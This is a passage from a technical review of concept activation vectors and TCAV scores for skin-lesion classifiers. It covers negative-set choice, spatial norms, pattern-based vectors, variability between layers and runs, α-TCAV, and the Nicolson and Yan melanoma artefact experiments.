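An analyst working with dermoscopic images might take ruler examples from derm7pt and images without rulers from ISIC 2019, where gel bubbles are only about half as common. The "ruler" vector would then also point towards gel bubbles and any other difference between the two collections. Drawing both sets from one collection avoids this problem, though ruler images may still differ from the rest in other ways, such as lesion size.

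Rulers among the negatives do less harm to this kind of vector. If a fifth of the negatives contain rulers and resemble the positive examples, the average of all the negatives is 0.8μ₀ + 0.2μ₊, where μ₀ is the average of the negatives without rulers and μ₊ is the average of the positives. Subtracting this from μ₊ leaves 0.8(μ₊ − μ₀). The vector is a fifth shorter but points in the same direction, so its TCAV score does not change. With small sets, however, chance variation can more easily obscure the shorter difference.

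Schnoor and colleagues deliberately attacked TCAV to show how badly it can fail in the worst case. Using activations from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they manipulated the vector so that the slopes for chosen classes had whichever sign they wanted, which pushes the TCAV score towards 0 or 1. They call the usual choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and argue that earlier work had largely overlooked its influence. The attack shows that TCAV is vulnerable, but gives little indication of how far an ordinary, careless choice of negatives would shift the score.

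There is no single correct negative set. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) draws negatives uniformly from the network's training images, while *ConEx* (2026) uses examples of other concepts, as in a relative CAV. The two choices can give different vectors and scores. The choice of negatives caused a problem in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma experiment, where vectors for opposite clinical signs resembled each other when they shared negatives.

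### Where the artefact appears in the picture

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has a separate set of weights for each position in the grid. It can therefore represent "ruler at the bottom" instead of "ruler anywhere". To see which positions a vector draws on, Nicolson and colleagues fold the flattened vector back into its grid and calculate the length of the part at each position:

s(i, j) = √(Σ_d v(i, j, d)²),

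where i and j give the row and column, and d runs over the activations at that position. They call these values the spatial norms.

In the late ResNet-50 layer with 7 × 7 positions, a vector of length 1 that draws equally on all positions has a spatial norm of 1/7, or about 0.14, at each. If the vector drew equally on the four corners and on nothing else, the norm would be 0.5 at each corner and 0 elsewhere.

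The norms matter because the slope S(x) is a sum of contributions from all positions. Each contribution is the dot product of the gradient and the CAV at that position, so it cannot be larger than the product of their lengths. A position where the spatial norm is close to zero therefore adds almost nothing to the slope. A large norm doesn't guarantee a large contribution, since the gradient there may be zero. Averaging the CAV's weights at each position instead of taking their norm can be misleading, because large positive and negative weights would cancel out even where they strongly affect the slope.

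For imaging artefacts, the expected patterns are fairly clear:

| Concept | Expected spatial norms | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | High in all four corners | High in the centre, where the lesion is |
| Dark borders | High along the edges that the borders cover | High along one edge only |
| Ruler | No strong overall pattern | High on the side where most example rulers lie |

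Somewhat lower norms in the centre would not be surprising in the ruler row, because rulers usually lie beside the lesion. Matching the expected pattern does not prove that the vector captures the intended artefact, because a vector that draws on the corners could be responding to shadows, hair or the colour of the surrounding skin.

The norm of a single concept vector can also vary across positions by chance. For stripes in ImageNet photographs, Nicolson and colleagues found a different pattern for each random set of negative examples, but the average over many vectors was nearly uniform. A uniform average therefore does not mean that each vector weights all positions equally.

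The position of the concept in the example images can change the TCAV score. In another version of Elements, some classes depended on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". Two vectors labelled "striped" were trained, one on images with stripes on the left and the other on images with stripes on the right. For the class on the left, the "left" vector scored high, while the "right" vector's score often did not differ significantly from the null score. Likewise, a ruler vector trained on images with rulers at the bottom could miss a network's response to rulers at the top.

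Randomly flipping the probe images horizontally and vertically is a sensible correction for this. A skin lesion has no natural top or left side in a dermoscopic photograph, so a flipped image is still plausible and its artefact label stays the same. Suppose 80% of the dark-border examples have the border at the top and 20% at the bottom. If each image has an even chance of a vertical flip, the expected split becomes 50–50. The analyst has to flip the negatives too, or the vector may end up detecting flipped images.

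Flips can't move a border from the top to the side, which would take a 90-degree rotation. They also turn the numbers on a ruler into mirror writing, which the network may not have seen in training. Flips balance only the examples, so if the network itself represents a border at the top more strongly than one at the bottom, the norms can remain unequal, as they did for dark borders in the melanoma experiment.

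Another option is to build the correction into the classifier that supplies the vector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifiers matched the intended concept more closely when they were designed to respond the same way wherever it appears, or when they aligned with its location in the image. They propose judging a vector by how well it picks out the concept's region and withstands changes to the image, instead of by accuracy alone. However, ignoring position would suit rulers better than dark corners. A dark corner is defined partly by its position, so a vector that ignored position might confuse it with a dark lesion.

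Spatial norms cannot show this kind of dependence in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. Preliminary results from Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these models still have it. In one trained on Elements, vectors for the left and right gave different scores, though the differences were much smaller than in ResNet-50.

### Distractors and pattern-based vectors

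A concept vector can point the wrong way even when the positive and negative sets differ only in the artefact, because images within each set also vary in other ways, such as brightness. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) calls any signal unrelated to the concept a distractor. It shows that a linear classifier adjusts its weights to cancel distractors, which helps it separate the sets but turns its weight vector away from the concept.

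Suppose a layer has two activations:

a₁ = r + b and a₂ = b.

Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ = r + b and a₂ = b, where r is 1 if the image contains a ruler and 0 if not, and b is the brightness, which varies widely but has the same average in the sets with and without rulers. Neither activation alone reliably indicates whether a ruler is present. But a₁ − a₂ equals r, so a linear classifier with weights (1, −1) separates the sets perfectly. Scaled to length 1, its concept activation vector (CAV) is (0.71, −0.71). Adding a ruler to an image changes the activations by (1, 0). The CAV is 45 degrees away from that direction because the linear classifier uses a₂ to subtract brightness, even though a₂ contains no information about rulers.

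The error can affect the test in either direction:

| Gradient of the melanoma output | Actual effect of adding a ruler | Slope along the CAV |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Raises the output by 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | None | −0.71 |

In the first row, the test misses a real effect. In the second, it finds a negative sensitivity that does not exist. The classifier has perfect accuracy in both cases, so checking accuracy would not reveal the problem.

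Pahde and colleagues avoid it by reversing the regression. An ordinary classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. Their method predicts the activations from the label, using the model f(x) ≈ t·h + b, where t is the label, h is the direction they want to find and b is now a constant vector. The least-squares solution is

h = Σ (f(x) − f̄)(t − t̄) / (n σ_t²),

where f̄ and t̄ are averages over the n probe images and σ_t² is the variance of the label. This is the covariance of each activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label. If the label is simply 1 or 0, h reduces to the PatternCAV. In the example it gives (1, 0), because brightness is the same on average in both sets and drops out.

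Rescaling activations also affects the two kinds of vector differently. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 in every image multiplies its entry in the pattern-based vector by 1,000, which matches how much that activation now changes when a ruler appears. In unpenalised logistic regression, its weight becomes 1,000 times smaller. Differences in scale between activations can therefore turn a classifier's vector away from the concept unless the analyst first puts the activations on a common scale. Pahde and colleagues say researchers often neglect this step.

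One study tested how well each kind of vector matched a concept's true direction by comparing the same images with and without a known concept. The change in activations, f(with) − f(without), gives the true direction for each image. The study used three collections: ISIC 2019 with a timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma images, X-rays of children's hands with brightness raised in 20% of one age group, and FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older image network, the pattern-based vectors had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than vectors from a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

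The better alignment improved some TCAV scores. Each class of FunnyBirds had one defining part, such as a particular beak or wing, and the other parts were random. An accurate network had to use the defining part, so its TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for every class, while vectors from classifiers fell short. The choice of vector made no difference to this result in ResNet-18, where all the methods reached the maximum.

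A second experiment used the vectors to repair networks that had learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. Pahde and colleagues trained each network further with a penalty on the squared slope along the artefact's vector, (∇h(f(x)) · v)². If v points in the wrong direction, the penalty suppresses the network's response to something other than the timestamp. After this training, they added a timestamp to every test image and measured accuracy.

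| Network | Before repair | Best result with a classifier's vector | Pattern-based vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The advantage was large for VGG-16, smaller but statistically significant for EfficientNet-B0, and not significant for the other two networks. With the pattern-based vectors, accuracy on images without timestamps fell by at most 0.02. With real adhesive patches instead of timestamps, all the methods gave similar accuracies, probably because the patches had lowered accuracy less to begin with. In VGG-16, they had lowered it only from 0.83 to 0.75.

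These results support using pattern-based vectors to test sensitivity and classifiers to detect whether an artefact is present. But averaging removes only the distractors that are balanced between the two sets. If ruler images are brighter than the negatives on average, brightness stays in the pattern-based vector, as it did in the example of the darker camera. Correlated concepts also remain entangled, and Pahde and colleagues leave separating them to future work.

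### Changing the image collection

All of these influences can change when the examples come from a different collection. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on a single scene-recognition network. They trained vectors for 32 everyday concepts twice, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. The concepts were easy to detect in both collections, with an average AUC of 0.92 in ADE20k and 0.88 in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087. The highest similarity was 0.267, for ceilings, and the similarity for rocks was slightly negative.

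The researchers suspect that the low similarity comes from differences between the collections. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Distractors and chance may also contribute, since even two classifiers fitted to different samples from one collection would not give identical vectors. The comparison doesn't cover TCAV scores, which can be similar even when the vectors differ. Still, similarities this low make it risky to assume that a ruler vector from one hospital's images means the same as one from another's. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training data.

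In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues report that TCAV is largely unaffected by a change of dataset. They tested 48 networks, using 16 designs trained on each of three skin-lesion collections (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK). They took all the examples that defined their concepts from derm7pt and changed only the images on which they computed the slopes. Their results therefore do not show what happens when the probe set comes from a different collection.

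For that narrower question, the scores were stable. The researchers combined the TCAV scores for several clinical signs, reversing some so that 1 always meant the influence a dermatologist would expect. The median combined score differed between collections by 0.022 on average, though the difference reached 0.238 for one network. Combining scores can hide changes in individual concepts that cancel out. The layer they used, just after the last convolutional layer, may also have contributed to the stability. If the rest of the network is nearly linear, the slope hardly varies between images, and the score will be similar whichever collection they come from. The study tested clinical signs, not artefacts. An analyst looking for reliance on rulers has more reason to vary the source of the concept examples than the source of the melanomas being scored.

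## Why scores change between layers and between repeated runs

TCAV scores can differ even when the network, the ruler examples and the melanomas stay the same. The score may be above the null score at one layer and below it at another, as it was for rulers in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma experiment. It may also change when an analyst repeats the test at the same layer with new random negatives.

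### When vectors in two layers are equivalent

Take an earlier layer with activations a, and let f now stand for the part of the network between it and a later layer, so that the later activations are f(a). Let u be the ruler CAV at the earlier layer and v the ruler CAV at the later one. Nicolson and colleagues call the two vectors consistent if

f(a + u) = f(a) + v

for every image. In other words, adding u at the earlier layer must have exactly the same effect on the later activations as adding v there.

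Few functions meet this condition. Since v is the same for every image, differentiating both sides with respect to a removes it and leaves f′(a + u) = f′(a). The derivative therefore repeats whenever a moves by u. A derivative of this kind is the sum of a constant average M and a part that oscillates around zero, and integrating it gives

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,

where g repeats with period u, M is a matrix and b is a constant. Substituting this into the condition gives v = Mu. The linear part cannot be missing, because v would then be zero and would not define a direction. A purely linear f also qualifies, since a constant g counts as periodic.

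The layers of a real network contain non-linearities that break the condition. With a single activation and u = 1, ReLU gives:

| a | ReLU(a) | ReLU(a + 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single v matches all three changes. The researchers do not prove that a trained network could never take the periodic form, but they think its period is unlikely to coincide with a CAV.

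The researchers also measured how far real vectors are from meeting the condition. In ResNet-50, they moved the activations along the "striped" vectors by about 1% of the activations' average length and calculated the distance between the two sides of the equation. The distance was smaller than for random vectors, so the "striped" vectors in different layers do have something in common. But it stayed above zero even when they adjusted v to minimise it.

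### Why scores can agree or disagree anyway

The condition is much stricter than agreement between TCAV scores. It requires every later activation to match, whereas TCAV depends only on whether one output rises or falls. Suppose the later layer has two activations, and the gradient of the melanoma output with respect to them is (1, 0) for two images. A small step along the earlier ruler vector changes the later activations in the direction (0.5, 3) for one image and (0.2, −4) for the other. If the later ruler vector is (1, 0), the two vectors are far from consistent. Yet every slope is positive, so the TCAV score is 1 at both layers.

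Even if the condition were met, the scores at the two layers could still disagree. The function f(a) = a + sin(2πa) meets it with u = v = 1, but its slope is negative for some values of a. TCAV uses an infinitely small step, so it could find opposite signs at the two layers even though a full step has the same effect at both. Inconsistency in the strict sense therefore does not explain all contradictory scores.

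The chain rule of calculus gives a better explanation. Let J be the matrix of slopes of f for a given image, and let h₁ and h₂ compute the output from the earlier and later layers. If no connection bypasses the later layer, then

∇h₁(a) · u = ∇h₂(f(a)) · Ju.

The sensitivity to u at the earlier layer equals the sensitivity to Ju at the later one. The scores can differ only because the analyst fits v separately, and v is not the same as Ju. When the scores at two layers contradict each other, the two vectors labelled "ruler" therefore represent different changes to the activations. The contradiction does not mean that the network treats rulers as evidence for melanoma at one layer and against it at another.

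Nicolson and colleagues speculate that vectors in different layers represent different components of a concept. When they generated images to match the "car" vectors as closely as possible, the images showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars for later ones. Distractors and entanglement could also turn the vector in different directions at different layers.

CAV accuracy often does not help decide between layers. In a version of Elements with five shapes, the "cross" concept had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the shape CAVs were more than 93% accurate at both. In ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on the tiger and leopard outputs at the last layer tested, while results at earlier layers suggested no sensitivity, although accuracy was above 96% at every layer tested.

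### Measuring agreement between layers

To find out how common such contradictions are, the researchers defined a layer-consistency score based on the layers with significant results:

consistency = |2(k/L − 0.5)|,

where L is the number of layers and k is the number whose TCAV score lies above that layer's null score. If three of four layers are above the null score, k/L is 0.75 and the consistency is 0.5. It is 1 if all four layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly.

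| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share with a consistency of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Share with a consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

The ImageNet figures cover eight late layers of ResNet-50. If each layer's score fell above or below the null score at random, the mean consistency would be about 0.27, so the layers agree far more than they would by chance. Complete disagreement is rare, but in about one combination in seven, at least a quarter of the layers score on the opposite side of the null score from the rest.

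The measure favours concepts with few significant results. A ruler concept that was significant at only one layer would have a perfect consistency of 1, because there would be no second layer to compare it with. The measure also gives a TCAV score of 0.55 the same weight as one of 0.95.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, which reveals contradictions between them but also increases the risk of false alarms. With eight independent tests at a threshold of 0.01, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%, even if the t-test is otherwise sound.

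### Combining the layers into one vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, propose to remove the disagreement by building a single "global" vector for each concept. Their method has three stages:

1. For each layer, a small network learns to compress that layer's CAVs to a standard length, and a matching decoder learns to restore them.
2. Further training makes the compressed vectors for the same concept more alike across layers, and less like vectors trained on random images.
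3. A fusion network combines the aligned vectors into one. The decoders translate this vector back into each layer, where the analyst computes TCAV scores in the usual way.

For the zebra class in GoogLeNet, an older image network, the scores became much more even:

| Concept | Mean score, before → after | Standard deviation across layers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 → 0.699 | 0.185 → 0.042 |
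| Zigzagged | 0.647 → 0.503 | 0.232 → 0.027 |
| Dotted | 0.463 → 0.373 | 0.218 → 0.019 |

However, the fusion network's training penalises variance in the TCAV scores across layers, so a smaller spread shows that the training worked, not that the new scores are more accurate. A second penalty keeps the decoded vectors close to the aligned originals. When He and colleagues removed the penalties that preserve the original vectors, the scores for stripes collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer, which made them consistent but uninformative about the concept.

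The balance between the penalties also affects the result. The mean score for stripes was 0.699 with the default ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of low variance, and 0.841 with equal weights. With equal weights, the standard deviation across layers was 0.172, almost as high as before. The experiment does not show which mean is right, because nobody knows how much GoogLeNet's zebra output depends on stripes. The vector also depends on the class under test, since the variance penalty uses that class's gradients.

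The researchers tested their method on everyday photographs, not medical images. If an artefact had contradictory scores, a global vector would replace them with a single score, but the analyst would no longer see the contradiction, which was a sign that the original vectors represented different things.

### More negatives steady the vector

Scores at a single layer also vary between runs because each run uses a different random set of negatives. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau keep the positive examples fixed and increase the number of negatives, N. They measure a CAV's variability as the sum of the variances of its entries. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this sum falls in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many negatives should reduce it to a tenth.

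They checked this on several kinds of data. For images, they used between 10 and 300 negatives, trained 50 vectors at each size, and fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variability. The constant b is a floor that more negatives do not lower. The curves for one layer of ResNet-50, with texture concepts such as stripes, give these values:

| How the CAV was made | Variability with 10 negatives | With 300 negatives |
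|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (PatternCAV) | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If variability followed a pure 1/N law, it would fall thirtyfold. It fell by a factor of about 21 with PatternCAV, but did not even halve with the support vector machine. This matters in practice because the original TCAV software uses a support vector machine by default.

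Adding negative examples stabilised the TCAV scores less than the vectors. With logistic regression at the same layer, the fitted curve implies that the standard deviation of the score fell from about 0.07 with 10 negatives to 0.04 with 300, and would hardly fall further with more. In one layer of a network that classifies film reviews, the lower limit of the standard deviation was about 0.15, so one run could easily give a score of 0.6 and the next 0.4.

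### Why a neutral concept gives a coin flip

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the floor to images whose slope along the CAV is zero or nearly zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the slope's sign.

Suppose the measured slope for one melanoma is μ, the value it would have with unlimited data, plus random error from the choice of examples. If the error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√N, the measured slope is positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

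| True slope μ | 100 images | 400 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 84% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01σ | 54% | 58% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With enough images, the measured slope will have the correct sign unless the true slope is exactly zero, although a very small slope may require an impractical number of images. If the concept is neutral and the true slope is zero, more images bring the measured slope closer to zero, but it is still as likely to be positive as negative. Its contribution to the score is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 1/4, the highest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

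All the slopes in a run use the same CAV, so they tend to change sign together, and averaging over hundreds of melanomas doesn't fully cancel out these random changes in sign. If the slopes are normally distributed with mean zero, and the slopes of every pair of images have correlation ρ, the variance of the class score approaches arcsin(ρ)/(2π) as the number of melanomas grows. The standard deviation is then about 0.13 for a correlation of 0.1, and 0.29 for a correlation of 0.5. Late layers are especially prone to this because their gradients tend to be more alike from image to image.

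A classifier that ignores rulers completely may produce a ruler score of 0.8 in one run and 0.2 in the next. A single extreme score is therefore not evidence of sensitivity, and scores for an irrelevant artefact would tend to vary widely between runs.

Averaging the score over runs reduces its spread. The variance of the average of s independent runs is the variance of one run divided by s, so if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.29, the average of 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.05. Wenkmann and Garreau split 2,000 random images into separate sets and found that the average score became steadier as they increased the number of sets. They recommend many runs with moderately sized negative sets for a stable score, and one large negative set for a stable vector.

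### Replacing the sign with a probability

Splitting the images leaves fewer for each vector, which makes the vectors noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5, as Schnoor and colleagues point out in their paper on α-TCAV. In the table above, a melanoma with a slope of 0.1σ has a positive measured slope 98% of the time with 400 images. Dividing those images into four sets of 100 lowers its expected score to 0.84.

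α-TCAV keeps all the images together and changes the way it counts the slopes. Ordinary TCAV gives an image 1 if its slope S is positive and 0 if not. α-TCAV gives it Φ(αS), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the slope is zero. The constant α sets how steep the rise is. A very large α reproduces ordinary TCAV, while an α near zero gives every image about 0.5.

The researchers derive a calibrated α of 1/τ for each image, where τ is the standard deviation of that image's slope when the CAV is trained on new samples. The image then contributes Φ(S/τ), which is the probability that the true slope is positive, assuming normal errors and no prior expectation about the slope. To find τ, the analyst estimates the covariance matrix Σ of the CAV's entries and calculates τ² = zᵀΣz, where z is the image's gradient.

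Here are three invented melanomas, each with τ = 0.4:

| Slope S | S/τ | Ordinary TCAV | Calibrated α-TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −0.04 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Class score | | 0.67 | 0.72 |

If a slightly different CAV changes the last slope from −0.04 to 0.04, the ordinary score rises from 0.67 to 1, while the calibrated score rises only from 0.72 to 0.74.

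A second setting, α = 1/(τ√(s − 1)), gives the same expected score as averaging s separate runs, but its variance is no larger and it requires training only one CAV. For a neutral slope, the variance is about a third lower. Schnoor and colleagues therefore recommend using all the examples to train a single CAV, estimating τ separately for each image, and choosing between the two settings depending on whether the analyst wants a probability or a match with the older method. This advice only partly conflicts with Wenkmann and Garreau's, because an analyst who keeps the ordinary sign-based score still needs repeated runs to steady it.

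The calibrated version only partly solves the problem of the neutral concept. Dividing by τ rescales the error to the same size however many images the analyst uses. If an image's true slope is zero, its calibrated value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.9 is unremarkable. Calibration reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.29, but using more data does not reduce it further.

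Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, not medical images. They used a ResNet-18 with a newly trained final part, repeated the training with three random seeds, and examined ten attributes and ten classes. For each setting they drew 250 sets of examples, each totalling 40, 160 or 400 images. Ordinary TCAV was the most variable method, and the setting that matches repeated runs was the least variable. The concepts' ranking hardly changed.

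To judge accuracy, they compared the scores with the signs given by more precise reference vectors, which they made in two ways. The simple reference contrasted all birds that had an attribute with all that did not. The species-balanced reference made this contrast within each species and then averaged the results, so that it did not confuse the attribute with the species that usually have it. The calibrated setting agreed best with the simple reference, but the other setting was more robust against the species-balanced one. With some of the smoothed methods, the error against the species-balanced reference rose slightly as the number of images grew, because the random error shrank and left the difference in direction more visible.

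The same could happen with rulers if they are more common beside melanomas. A larger sample would then make the estimate more precise, but the vector would still partly represent melanoma. Both references were also concept vectors, so the experiment tested whether a noisy vector agrees with a better-estimated one, not whether changing a bird's appearance would change the classification.

### What the p-value covers

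All the ruler vectors in the standard test share the same positive images, melanomas and network, and only the negatives change. The p-value for the difference in scores therefore accounts only for chance variation from redrawing the negatives. It does not measure how much the result would change with a new set of ruler images.

That omission can be large. For PatternCAV, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the vector as

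Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of negative and positive images, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the activations vary within each group. If both groups vary equally and each has 50 images, half of the variance comes from the positives. With 500 negatives and 50 positives, the positives account for 91% of it. Increasing the number of negatives, or training more vectors, does nothing to reduce this part.

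In the earlier invented example, the mean scores of 0.62 for rulers and 0.50 for random vectors differed by 3.6 standard errors. Suppose that collecting new ruler images would typically shift the ruler mean by 0.10. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error of the difference from 0.033 to 0.105, so the difference is 1.1 standard errors and no longer significant. Training 500 vectors instead of 30 would make the original p-value much smaller, but the result would be no more likely to be repeated with new ruler images.

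| What could change in a repeat of the study | Changed in the standard test? | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative images | Yes | Draw new random sets |
| Positive images | No | Resample them, or collect new ones |
| Melanomas used for the score | No | Resample them, or use another collection |
| Trained network | No | Train it again with different random seeds |

Resampling the positives means drawing a new set of the same size from the existing ruler images, with repeats allowed, and refitting the vector. The spread of the resulting scores shows how much they depend on individual images. Resampling, like redrawing the negatives, cannot reveal a bias that all the ruler images share. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of positive images and found that larger sets generally gave steadier vectors and slopes, while TCAV scores were again less predictable.

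An analyst needs to retrain the network only when the claim covers more than that one network. A hospital that wants to know whether its own classifier is sensitive to rulers can test that classifier alone. A researcher who claims that networks trained on ISIC 2019 become sensitive to rulers needs to test several separately trained networks. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two networks with the same accuracy may respond to rulers differently. Computing thirty vectors from one network doesn't measure this variation, because all thirty come from the same training run.

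## The melanoma experiment on dark corners, dark borders and rulers

Nicolson and colleagues tried their own checks on a melanoma classifier to see whether it was sensitive to dark corners, dark borders and rulers. They modelled the experiment on an earlier study of the same artefacts, *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which used concept vectors to find artefacts that mislead skin-cancer networks and to retrain the networks to stop using those artefacts.

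### Finding artefacts by grouping heatmaps

Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell melanomas from benign lesions. It reached an AUC of 0.86 on test images. They then looked for artefacts in four steps:

1. They took a random sample of training images and made a heatmap of each with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions contributing most to an output.
2. They applied a Fourier transform to each heatmap, which describes it as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and attached the image itself so that appearance counted as well as position.
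3. A clustering program grouped the results by similarity.
4. A person looked through the groups, named the artefact that the images in each one shared, and discarded groups without a clear theme.

The groups linked melanoma predictions with dark corners, dark borders, hair and gel bubbles, and benign predictions with dark borders or rulers. The method also passed a simple check on a network trained on SynthDerm, a set of computer-generated lesions in which only the melanomas have surgical markings. It correctly identified the markings as the artefact behind the network's melanoma predictions.

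A heatmap that is bright over a dark corner does not show that the diagnosis would change if the corner were clear. The training data may also have made artefacts more useful as cues than they are in ISIC 2019 alone. Yan and colleagues combined the whole ISIC 2020 collection with all the melanomas from ISIC 2019, for a total of 37,648 images. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) count 33,126 images in ISIC 2020, including 584 melanomas. About 4,500 of the 5,100 melanomas in the combined set therefore came from ISIC 2019, while every benign image came from ISIC 2020. If dark corners are more common in the 2019 images for any reason, they become a sign of melanoma in the combined set.

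### Training sets in which one class always has the artefact

To see how much harm an artefact could do, Yan and colleagues built ConfDerm, a collection of 3,576 real dermoscopic images in five subsets. In each subset, every training image of one class has a particular artefact. In the dark-border subset, for example, all the benign training images have dark borders and none of the benign test images do. They created these associations by selecting images rather than editing them, so images with an artefact may also share other features, such as the look of a particular camera.

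They also gave users a way to forbid an artefact. They trained vectors for 17 concepts (12 clinical signs and the five artefacts), using 70 positive and 70 negative images for each, and gave every image a score for each concept:

c = (f(x) · v) / ‖v‖².

A small network replaced the classifier's final layers and received only these 17 scores. If a user wrote the rule "never use rulers", training added a penalty for any dependence of the output on the ruler score:

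penalty = λ Σ (∂y/∂c)²,

where y is the sum of the network's outputs for an image, c is the image's ruler score, and the large Σ adds up the values for all the training images. With λ set to 2,000, the new network had a strong incentive to keep its output constant when the ruler score changed.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The two classes were the same size, so guessing would score 50.

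| Class and artefact | Ordinary network | Concept scores, no rule | Artefact forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, dark corners | 60.9 | 59.4 | 83.2 |
| Benign, dark borders | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Benign, rulers | 77.9 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Benign, hair | 64.3 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Melanoma, gel bubbles | 60.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

The dark-corner result is the most striking. The ordinary network recognised only 23% of the melanomas in the test set. Its overall accuracy was 61%, so it must have classified about 98% of the benign lesions correctly, which means it labelled most lesions benign. Forbidding dark corners raised the share of melanomas recognised to 85%, although the overall accuracy implies that the share of benign lesions classified correctly fell to roughly 81%. This is good evidence that a ResNet-50 will rely on dark corners if every melanoma in its training set has them.

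The evidence for rulers is much weaker. Forbidding them raised accuracy by 2.5 points, but accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 6 points. Either the network relied little on rulers or the rule did not remove the reliance. Low accuracy in the first column could also reflect a small training set rather than reliance. A comparison network trained on equally many images without the association would have separated these two explanations.

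ConfDerm's associations are also far stronger than natural ones. In ISIC 2019, the correlation between dark corners and melanoma is only about 0.12. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* reports a different outcome. Its researchers labelled 10,250 images and assembled a set with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. When the training images included dark corners, the network learned to ignore them instead of treating them as a sign of melanoma.

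### The network and the probe images

Yan and colleagues took all their vectors from one layer and judged their method by accuracy after retraining, without computing TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues wanted to know whether vectors for the same kinds of concept would be consistent across several layers, and what conclusions they would draw from a TCAV analysis using them. The earlier training data were not public, so they built a similar classifier by fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019 to separate melanoma from benign lesions. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on validation images.

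The probe images came from derm7pt, whose expert labels supplied 12 clinical concepts. Five of the checklist's signs come in a regular and an irregular form: pigment network, vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation, streaks, and dots and globules. The other two concepts are the blue-whitish veil and regression structures. Nicolson and colleagues labelled three artefacts by hand:

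- Dark corners: a circular aperture has left the corners of the image black.
- Dark borders: the image contains rectangular blacked-out areas.
- Ruler: the image contains a ruler.

The researchers used 70 images per concept and trained 30 vectors for each concept, each with a different random set of negatives. That number of images is hard to reconcile with DermArtifactDB, which reports dark corners in only 1.7% of derm7pt's 1,011 dermoscopic images, or about 17, even though its criterion also covers black borders. The two teams may have used different criteria to distinguish dark corners from ordinary shading.

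### Why the clinical vectors failed

The clinical signs served as a comparison for the artefacts, but with random images as negatives, the vectors for the signs were barely better than guessing. Nicolson and colleagues therefore switched to negatives that experts had labelled "absent" for the sign in question, which helped somewhat. The table shows the accuracies on held-back images alongside those of Yan and colleagues.

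| Concepts | Negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical signs | Random images | 50–65% |
| Clinical signs | Sign labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Dark corners, dark borders, rulers | Random images | 80–90% |
| Clinical signs in Yan and colleagues | Not specified | 62.5–77.5% |
| Artefacts in Yan and colleagues | Not specified | 100% |

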